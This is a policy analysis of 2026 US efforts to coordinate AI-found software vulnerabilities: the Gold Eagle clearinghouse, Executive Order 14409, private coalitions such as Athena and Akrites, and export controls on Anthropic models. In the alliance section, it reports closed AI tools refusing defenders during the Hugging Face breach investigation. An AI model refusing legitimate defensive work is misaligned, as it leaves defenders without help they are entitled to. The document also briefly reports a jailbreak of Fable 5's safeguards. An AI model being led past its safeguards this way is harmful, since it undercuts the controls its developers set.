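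IBM and Red Hat began selling Lightwell on July 8 in two forms, according to IBM (2026). Lightwell Network gives subscribers a library of repaired packages. The library had more than 6,500 entries at launch, and IBM expected it to grow into the millions. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier lets a member report a vulnerability privately and request a fix for a particular version before the public learns of the flaw. At launch IBM offered that service only to financial companies, but it planned to add government, healthcare and telecommunications. The two companies also send their fixes to the original open-source projects, whose maintainers decide whether to accept them.

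### Athena

Chainguard, which sells rebuilt and hardened versions of open-source packages, announced the Athena coalition on June 16 after running it privately for months. The other founding members included the banks BNY and JPMorganChase and the technology companies Cisco, Cloudflare, Docker and Corridor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*.

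Members send findings through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges the duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the latest version already contains a fix. It then builds a repaired version, which members can use for 30 days before the flaw becomes public. Network and security companies in the coalition also get the details so they can block attacks on customers who have not installed the patch, such as a rural water plant with no security staff. If the flaw exists in the latest version, Chainguard hands the fix to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project, which takes it to the maintainers. If only older versions are affected, Chainguard handles the disclosure itself, as Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* explains.

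This arrangement protects members first. Outsiders get the patch a month later, although some are protected earlier through a network provider that belongs to the coalition.

At the launch, Chainguard reported more than 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected the first coordinated disclosures in about a month, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. Chainguard announced that disclosures had begun on September 28, more than two months later than he expected. The patch count does not show how many flaws remain, because one patch can fix several. Chainguard argued in July that a clearinghouse should be judged by how quickly it turns findings into fixes and how many of those fixes the original projects accept. It promised to publish both figures and warned that the early ones would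 not look good.

### Akrites

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, announced Akrites on June 25. The founding members included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Citi and JPMorganChase, as well as Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat, the companies behind Athena and Lightwell. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the foundation, supplied the initial money. In March the fund had taken joint charge of $12.5 million in grants from AI and cloud companies for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026).

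Unlike the other two, Akrites works mainly for maintainers. A shared response team collects, merges and validates reports, prepares a fix and coordinates disclosure. The aim is for a maintainer to hear from one partner instead of dozens of companies, each with its own report and perhaps its own patch. The Linux Foundation (2026) also promised to work with critical infrastructure operators on installing patches and to coordinate with governments.

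Some open-source developers were suspicious of Akrites. One had heard that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for any project that did not fix its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied on a security mailing list that, according to the announcement, Akrites takes that role only when a critical package has no active maintainer. Another developer feared that Akrites would duplicate the private list on which Linux distributors receive fixes before they are published. Coopersmith (2026) replied that this list deals only with the last stage, after a project has a fix, but added that Akrites had not yet contacted the list directly.

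Francis Perron (2026), who directs the response team, confirmed on August 4 that Akrites would normally have a patch ready before approaching a project. The team was still "shaping up" and was only starting to consider how to work with the distributors.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chipmaker NVIDIA and more than 35 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance after Akrites. Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Palantir joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out. The alliance shares tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and for controlling AI agents. Microsoft, for example, contributed a system in which several AI agents look for bugs, debate them and try to prove that an attacker could exploit them.

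The alliance also has a political aim. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. Its main example is a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, where closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff instead used an open model on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The example supports giving defenders access to capable open models, but it has little bearing on who should collect and sort vulnerability reports. The alliance is therefore the weakest of the four as a substitute for a government clearinghouse.

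### Whether a federal clearinghouse was needed

In August, a month after the White House launched Gold Eagle, Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here." Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, thought the private sector was doing a great job. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so Stamos had a stake in one of the alternatives. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, found it unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give more resources to the existing structures for sharing vulnerabilities.

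The private projects had produced few results when Stamos praised them. When Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2, Lightwell was the only one of the four already announced. In August, Akrites was still organising itself and Athena had not begun its disclosures. The chief executive of Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, said in June that fewer than 5 percent of the thousands of validated open-source vulnerabilities from recent months had a patch. The industry had not solved the problem, but this doesn't prove that a government programme would have worked faster.

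The projects also left gaps. Lightwell's private reporting service initially excluded power companies, water utilities and hospitals. Akrites, Athena and Lightwell all concentrate on open-source software, so a flaw in a commercial product or an industrial controller would normally fall outside all three. CISA and CERT/CC already handled such flaws, so this gap is a reason for government coordination but not necessarily for a new programme.

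The best argument for federal involvement is that the government may have information that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which systems a foreign government is trying to enter, so officials could tell developers which flaws to fix first. They could also tell operators in every sector what to do, including those who cannot patch their equipment and need another way to reduce the risk. Lorenc, despite running a private clearinghouse, called this "a really important role for the government".

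The case for a government service that checks reports is weaker. Lorenc thought the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. The experience of curl and the Linux kernel only partly supports this, since their maintainers saw few invented reports by the spring but still had to sort vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs and recognise duplicates. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that did this before reports reached maintainers would have "real value if it is executed well". She thought coordinating the government's own scanning was a more realistic goal than coordinating everyone else's.

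Adding another clearinghouse also has drawbacks. Moussouris warned that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract criminals and foreign governments. The private collections carry the same risk. Chainguard argued that a few large clearinghouses could work together but that dozens would set conflicting deadlines and send competing fixes to the same projects. It did not expect one clearinghouse to displace the others, partly because no country would send unpublished flaws in its own critical infrastructure through another country's system. That concern matters less to the US government, because American organisations run Akrites, Athena and Lightwell.

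These arguments make a stronger case for a federal role in setting priorities and reaching infrastructure operators than for a new organisation to fill that role. Stamos pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of alerting the country to vulnerabilities, and that the Trump administration had since cut the agency's staff and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators. Instead of Gold Eagle, Stamos proposed hiring at CISA again and rebuilding those partnerships.

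## Executive Order 14409 and its instruction to form a clearinghouse, June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In one paragraph, Section 2(d), he assigned the job of forming a clearinghouse to the Treasury Department rather than CISA. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use one to direct how agencies use their existing powers and money, but not to give them money that Congress has not approved.

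### Drafting the order in May

Treasury became involved in AI policy because of warnings from banks. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that financial institutions had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems through which banks pay each other. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

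Officials considered several approaches over the next few weeks. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. Another idea was for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI systems that federal, state and local governments planned to use. One source told Axios that work on this had begun before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

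By May 8, the White House had a draft order that would have extended existing programmes for sharing security information to AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). The draft did not require government approval of new models. The proposed extension was probably a forerunner of the clearinghouse. An older model was the centre for sharing information about AI security threats that the administration's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* notes the resemblance. But the plan gave the Department of Homeland Security a leading role in that centre, while the order gave Treasury the lead in the clearinghouse.

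The change probably had more to do with people than institutions. Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was responding too slowly to Mythos, and the two disagreed about who was responsible for what, according to anonymous officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from the White House. It has 85 employees and few powers of its own, so its influence depends largely on the president's confidence in the director (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*).

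Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave a different reason on June 3, when a Republican congressman asked him why CISA was not in charge. Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain, and that Treasury and CISA could do more together than Homeland Security could do alone. His answer explains why Treasury should take part but not why it should lead, since criminals also attack hospitals and utilities for money.

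Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, with the leaders of the main AI companies present. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president to object. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and help China (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" (Seddiq, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*). Some reports also attributed the cancellation to the number of chief executives who could not attend.

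These objections concerned the review of models, not the clearinghouse. Section 2(d) is identical in the order Trump signed and the May draft that Gizmodo published in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The most important change elsewhere cut the government's time to examine a new model from 90 days to 30.

Before the Senate Finance Committee on June 3, Bessent told Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, that the only difference from an earlier draft was a tighter deadline for the clearinghouse, 30 days instead of 90. Warner called the order "watered-down" and remembered a draft that went beyond voluntary cooperation, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Neither description matches the leaked draft, which already gave the clearinghouse 30 days and made cooperation voluntary. Both men may have had other versions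 in mind.

### What Section 2(d) requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury Secretary to "form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, by July 2. It does not explain what counts as forming one, so Treasury could arguably have met the deadline by setting up an organisation that was not yet ready to accept reports.

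Under Section 2(d), Treasury must act "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, so it has to ask for their views but does not need their approval. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, questions this arrangement because much of the government's technical expertise is in the agencies that Treasury only has to consult. The division of work among the agencies became clearer after the launch in July.

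Section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse five main functions but no procedure for carrying them out. Based on how the existing disclosure system works, these functions would require roughly the following.

| Function | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Coordinate and deconflict scanning | A current record of who is scanning which software, and participants who will share their plans and change them |
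| Discover vulnerabilities | Capable AI models, computing power, security specialists, and access to the software, including products whose source code is private |
| Validate vulnerabilities | Working copies of the affected versions, sometimes including industrial equipment, and analysts who can reproduce the failure |
| Coordinate and prioritise remediation | Knowledge of what attackers are doing and of where infrastructure operators use the software |
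| Coordinate and prioritise the distribution of patches | Vendors and maintainers who will write the patches, and a secure way to reach operators before attackers learn of the flaw |

Discovering flaws would take the government furthest from a coordinator's usual work. CERT/CC mostly waits for someone to report a flaw, whereas Section 2(d) calls for a clearinghouse that also looks for them. This could uncover flaws in software that no company has a commercial reason to examine, but it would also add to the number of reported flaws waiting for a patch.

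The section does not instruct the clearinghouse to write patches. It names the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators as voluntary collaborators, but not software vendors or open-source maintainers, who would have to do most of the repairs. Some AI companies, such as Google and Microsoft, are also major software vendors, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library belongs to neither named group.

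Despite the clearinghouse's name, Section 2(d) covers "software vulnerabilities" whether a person or an AI model found them and whether the code is open or private. It therefore includes vulnerabilities in the commercial products and industrial controllers that Akrites, Athena and Lightwell mostly leave out.

The order omits several matters that existing disclosure policies address. It sets no deadline for telling the public about a flaw and does not mention CVE identifiers. It also has no rule on whether the NSA, which both gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, may use an unpatched flaw it learns about through the clearinghouse.

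### Authority, money and participation

The order gives Treasury no new legal authority over software companies or infrastructure operators. Treasury cannot use it to make a vendor hand over source code, an AI company report what its models find, or a hospital install a patch. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers unchanged. It also bars anyone from suing the government on the basis of the order, so a company could not sue merely because Treasury missed the July deadline.

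The order also provides no new money. Section 5 makes all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has already approved. In a July 9 analysis, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The service found it unclear how the agencies would pay for the work. Treasury might have been able to use existing budgets, but validating thousands of reports requires skilled staff for years.

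The order does not define the "AI industry", explain how an organisation joins, or state what members must contribute and what they receive in return. Companies also had to judge their legal exposure without new protection from liability, which only Congress could provide.

Warner believed that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar weakness in the order's plan for reviewing AI models, which could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The clearinghouse may also be unable to get a confirmed flaw fixed if the vendor stays out. However, a legal duty to report would probably have needed an act of Congress, which would have taken much longer than 30 days to write.

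The service thought that the clearinghouse could strengthen critical infrastructure by giving operators timely information they could act on. Like Moussouris, it warned that attackers might target the sensitive data collected in one place. The danger would grow as the clearinghouse received more reports, because it would hold details of more unpatched flaws. Repairing flaws faster would reduce the risk by shortening the time in which a thief could use each one.

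An earlier federal programme shows how hard it can be to keep voluntary participants. The Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets organisations exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a central clearinghouse, cited government audits showing that the number of participants had fallen by 65 percent since 2020. By 2024, 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants remained, and one private platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection. Many operators ignored the information because it lacked the context they needed to act on it safely.

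The group concluded that the US government should let AI companies give their models directly to defenders, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The comparison has limits, because a confirmed vulnerability with a tested patch is much more useful than the address of a suspicious server. Glasswing also left thousands of findings unchecked and unpatched, so even with better tools, defenders still needed someone to coordinate repairs. But the audits are good evidence that a federal programme can lose its voluntary participants if what it sends them is not useful.

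### Tools, grants and hiring

Three other parts of Section 2 could affect whether the clearinghouse works. Section 2(c) required CISA to issue binding directives and other guidance by July 2 to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. The directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. The order offers help to state and local authorities and infrastructure operators without imposing requirements on them.

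That help was to include easier access to cybersecurity tools and, "where appropriate", to the most capable AI models. Section 2(c) gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should benefit. These organisations often have few security staff, so a warning from the clearinghouse may be of little use unless someone helps them act on it. The order does not fund the help or set a minimum level of service.

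Section 2(e) gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, 30 days to determine whether any existing grant programmes had money for applicants developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. It did not require the office to award any grants. The provision covered only detection, although by June maintainers already had far more reports than they could handle. Grants for writing or testing patches would have addressed that backlog more directly.

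Section 2(f) required the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. The deadline was August 1, a month after the clearinghouse's. The provision does not reserve any of the new staff for the clearinghouse.

### Early access to frontier models

Section 3 of the order directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

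The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. In the order's text, the 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public could wait longer than news reports suggest when they describe the period as a review before public release, as they often do.

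Early access is meant partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. A power company or a software vendor that gets a model before the public does can look for flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. It could then report what it finds to the clearinghouse, although Section 3 doesn't mention the clearinghouse or require trusted partners to report to it.

Choosing the partners gives officials considerable influence. The order sets no criteria for the choice, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that officials could favour some organisations over others, and that those left out would be less prepared for new threats. They still thought the benefits were worth the risk, because without a framework the government would get access through private arrangements with no stable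 rules.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, so CSIS expected the order to change little in practice. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

### The June export controls

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two new Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model for security work, and Fable 5 was a version for the general public with stronger safeguards. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it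 turned both models off for everyone.

Officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. The letter gave no details, so the fullest account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the evidence down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

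The directive's legal basis was unusual. The Commerce Department had not previously treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Still, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible, but the facts murky, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

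On June 26, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials were already deciding who could use a powerful model five weeks before the deadline for the framework meant to govern such choices. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

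On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by July 8.

### What became of "voluntary"

The export controls did not violate the order. Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating Section 3 as authority for a licensing system. Commerce relied on a different law, and Section 5 had preserved agencies' powers under such laws. But a developer deciding whether to accept a voluntary review now knew that the government could take a model off the market the same day it sent a letter.

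The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. It acknowledged that no single step amounted to licensing, but said that together they did. OpenAI's limited release is the best evidence for this view, since the company did what the government asked two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company may have wanted good relations for other reasons.

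The White House finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold for covered models but not the framework, as Axios noted in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the document with companies on August 4. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

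People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. The framework excluded open models, so it would give defenders no head start on a capable model that anyone could download.

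The sources could not say which organisations would count as trusted partners, so a utility or hospital hoping for early access had no published criteria to consult. On September 1 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for documents about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The National Cyber Director's office reached an agreement with the group that month but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

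The June controls governed who could use AI models and did not require anyone to share vulnerabilities, so participation in the clearinghouse remained legally voluntary. But the companies best able to supply it with findings were also asking the same administration to let them release their next models. This gave them a reason to cooperate that software vendors and open-source maintainers did not have.

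## The July 14 launch and the agencies that run Gold Eagle

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, twelve days after the deadline in Executive Order 14409. The deadline did not apply to the announcement, so Treasury may still have met it.

### What the White House announced

In its release, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities from many industries and to coordinate "scanning verifications". The release did not define "scanning verifications". The term could mean confirming flaws that a scan has flagged or checking which software participants have already scanned, and the order calls for both.

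According to the release, open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies built the system using the government's existing powers and resources, so the launch brought no new money or legal authority. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, spoke of "a wartime footing" and of relentlessly patching vulnerabilities. The White House gave no figures for reports received, flaws confirmed or patches distributed.

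National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and an unnamed senior White House official briefed reporters the same day. Cairncross said that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had helped build the platform that takes in reports. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the official said that Gold Eagle would prevent people from scanning for or fixing the same flaws twice and make sure that each flaw was real. A team of engineers from industry and government would then rank the flaws and fix them.

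The official told reporters that Gold Eagle was already taking in and validating vulnerabilities. But at launch its administrators were still creating a way to send details of unpatched flaws to the organisations that needed them without leaks. So when the White House described a system built to "receive and patch" vulnerabilities, it was partly describing what it intended the system to do.

Gold Eagle's own search for flaws was also still a plan. The official said closed AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help find vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The published accounts of the briefing don't indicate that the government had started these searches.

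Cairncross called open-source developers "important partners", and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme would focus heavily on their software. This partly made up for the order's omission of maintainers. It also brought Gold Eagle's focus closer to that of Akrites, Athena and Lightwell. Officials said little about the commercial products and industrial equipment that those projects mostly leave out.

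Some of the system was older than the announcement suggested. CyberScoop described the intake platform as new. CyberScoop and The Record both gave its name as "VINTS", apparently meaning VINCE, which had handled disclosure cases since 2020. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* called the programme "CISA with some extra bits". According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, the new part was a separate platform that gathers and sorts AI-generated reports before passing selected ones to VINCE.

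### What the announcement left out

The White House would not tell reporters which companies were taking part, according to CNN's Hadas Gold in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The private projects had all named founding members or early customers. Without the names, outsiders could not judge how much software the participants covered or whether the companies that write the patches had joined.

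Two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) listed other unanswered questions. Officials had not explained how they would choose which software to test, or whether every participant would receive the same findings. They had not said how long findings would stay within the programme, or whether a software company could warn its customers in the meantime. It was unclear whether vendors had promised to write patches, or whether operators had promised to install them.

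Who benefits from Gold Eagle depends on who gets its warnings and when. Suppose Gold Eagle confirms a flaw in a component that a hundred companies use, and ten of them participate. If only participants get an early warning, the other ninety stay exposed without knowing it. Warning everyone before a patch exists would also alert attackers. The White House announced no rule for Gold Eagle comparable to Athena's 30-day limit or CERT/CC's 45-day limit.

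Law firms disagreed on whether the public could use the clearinghouse. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* described it as not currently available for public use. Steptoe told clients that anyone could report a flaw through VINCE, and that the report would then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. Both could be partly right, because VINCE was open to the public but Gold Eagle had no published entry procedure. But K&L Gates described reports moving from Gold Eagle to VINCE. CISA did not publish its own explanation until August 14.

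### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the launch, Anthropic publicly promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) to "participate in the interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse" that the order had called for. It also promised to give officials its threat reports before publishing them.

Anthropic did not say what it would contribute to the clearinghouse. It could report the flaws its models find, lend staff, provide free access to a model, or do all three. The senior official said Mythos would help find vulnerabilities, but that may not be a contribution from Anthropic, since the government could be paying to use it.

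Anthropic made the commitment on the day the government lifted the export controls on its models. In the post, it also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide computing power for government tests. Anthropic said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had worked with officials on the order's approach for the previous ten weeks. The timing is consistent with Anthropic trying to repair its relations with the government, but there is no public evidence that officials made participation a condition of lifting the controls.

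OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar public commitment, but it could still be a participant, because the White House kept the list of participants private. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes reaching defenders through more than 35 products and services that its partners sell or operate.

### What each agency contributes

Treasury oversees the financial sector and already works with the large banks, some of which were among the first companies to use Mythos. Those banks saw early how many flaws such a model could find, and they have the staff to act on a warning. K&L Gates expected Gold Eagle to approach financial institutions first. In the White House release, Bessent spoke of protecting financial institutions and the financial system, and named no other sector.

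CISA has the most direct experience with this work. Its disclosure programme already brought researchers and vendors together through VINCE, and its responsibilities cover all critical infrastructure rather than one sector. It can also order civilian federal agencies to fix a flaw, which Treasury cannot do.

The Department of War sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. The institute is a federally funded research and development centre, a type of organisation that works for the government but must stay independent and generally may not compete with private companies. K&L Gates explained that these rules are meant to let companies share sensitive information without fear that a competitor will get it. The firm saw the choice of the institute as deliberate. A simpler explanation is that CERT/CC had coordinated disclosures since 1988 and already ran the platform.

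The NSA, part of the Department of War, collects intelligence on foreign hackers and employs specialists in finding and exploiting software flaws. It could tell Gold Eagle which flaws foreign governments are likely to use. It also advises on defence, and in the week of the launch it joined CISA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands in publishing advice on how organisations should work with researchers who report flaws (NSA, 2026). A presidential memorandum of June 5 also gave the NSA's AI Security Center the job of working with industry to protect advanced AI and data centres, according to the Congressional Research Service.

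The order requires Treasury to consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, but the White House release names only the Department of War. The omission may not be significant, since the NSA is part of that department, but it left companies without a public account of what the intelligence agency would do in the programme.

Cairncross's office coordinates the agencies and speaks for the programme. Cairncross led the July briefing, although the order had assigned Treasury to form the clearinghouse. His office is too small to process reports itself, so it is mainly useful for settling disagreements between departments.

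### Conflicting accounts of who is in charge

Descriptions of Gold Eagle's leadership continued to differ after the launch. CISA issued a fact sheet on August 14, and *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarised it for a government contracting news site. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September analysis by the law firm Wiley, described the leadership differently from the earlier accounts.

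| Account | Who runs Gold Eagle |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Treasury forms it, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |
| White House, July 14 | The White House, Treasury, CISA and the Department of War work with industry, with no named leader |
| The Record, July | Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA |
| CyberScoop, July | Treasury manages it, and the other agencies contribute |
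| Gold, July | Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly |
| Jamison on CISA's fact sheet, August | CISA launched it in collaboration with Treasury |
| *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, September | Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it |

Steptoe described the clearinghouse as "composed of" six senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the director of the NSA. But the order's text in the Federal Register requires Treasury to consult the others and does not make them members. Jamison's article says the order directed both Treasury and CISA to set up the clearinghouse, but it assigned that task to Treasury alone.

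Part of the confusion comes from the name "Gold Eagle", which the White House used for the whole clearinghouse, including the companies and the engineers who fix flaws. CISA's fact sheet used it for "a software capability" that takes in, validates and merges reports. CISA could therefore have launched the software while Treasury remained responsible for the programme. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA also described itself as helping to run the clearinghouse, which is a weaker claim than leading it.

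Most likely, Treasury has formal responsibility and CISA and the Software Engineering Institute do much of the daily work. This is an inference from the order and CISA's fact sheet. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported in July that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations.

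If Gold Eagle's engineers have time to work on only one of two flaws, one in payment software and the other in a controller for water pumps, somebody has to choose. Treasury's experience would help it judge the damage to banks, but CISA is better placed to compare the two flaws. Officials have not publicly said who would make the decision or how a water utility could challenge it.

Treasury also faces legal limits if it directs the work. K&L Gates noted that a federally funded research centre may work for an agency other than its sponsor only under limited conditions, including that private companies cannot otherwise provide the service. The firm did not call the arrangement unlawful, but advised contractors to watch how Treasury assigned work to an institute that the Department of War sponsors.

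### The dispute over Treasury's lead

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security objected to Treasury's role because researchers who report an unpatched flaw must trust the recipient to protect it, contact the right vendor and not punish them for finding it. She told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and vendors had built that trust with CERT/CC over decades and had working relationships with CISA. "Treasury has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships," she said.

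Alex Stamos had a different objection. He argued that the administration should rebuild CISA instead. In addition to the staff cuts and frozen partnerships at CISA, Trump had ended an important mechanism through which the agency worked with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By this argument, the administration created part of the problem that Gold Eagle was supposed to solve.

Doubts about the government's capacity went beyond CISA. In June, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) questioned how much cybersecurity talent remained in the administration as it prepared the clearinghouse. In August, CISA still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen, who told a security conference that month that the growing number of flaws found by AI called for "ruthless prioritization".

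The case for Treasury rests mainly on its relationship with the banks and on Bessent's early interest in the problem. In the spring, he pushed for a faster response. Gold Eagle has no budget of its own and cannot compel anyone to join, so it needs a senior official who will press other departments and companies to cooperate. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's argument about financially motivated threats also supports a role for Treasury.

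None of these reasons requires Treasury to handle vulnerability reports itself. If researchers and vendors can keep dealing with CERT/CC and CISA, which they already know, Moussouris's objection is much weaker. Stamos's objection is harder to answer. Treasury can bring banks into the programme, but it cannot replace the experienced staff CISA has lost or restore CISA's contacts with power companies and hospitals.

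A weak CISA would hurt smaller operators most. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thought Gold Eagle was a step in the right direction, particularly for local governments that cannot find and respond to vulnerabilities on their own, and described it in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* as a way to "level the playing field". Treasury's contacts with the largest banks do little for a small town's water system, so this benefit depends on CISA having staff who can reach such operators.

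### Whether the government could keep a reported flaw for intelligence use

Intelligence agencies use unpatched vulnerabilities to break into foreign computers. Telling the vendor about a vulnerability protects everyone who uses the software, but the agency eventually loses its access. The government weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials decide whether to notify a company about a flaw in its product or withhold the information so that agencies can use the flaw, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017).

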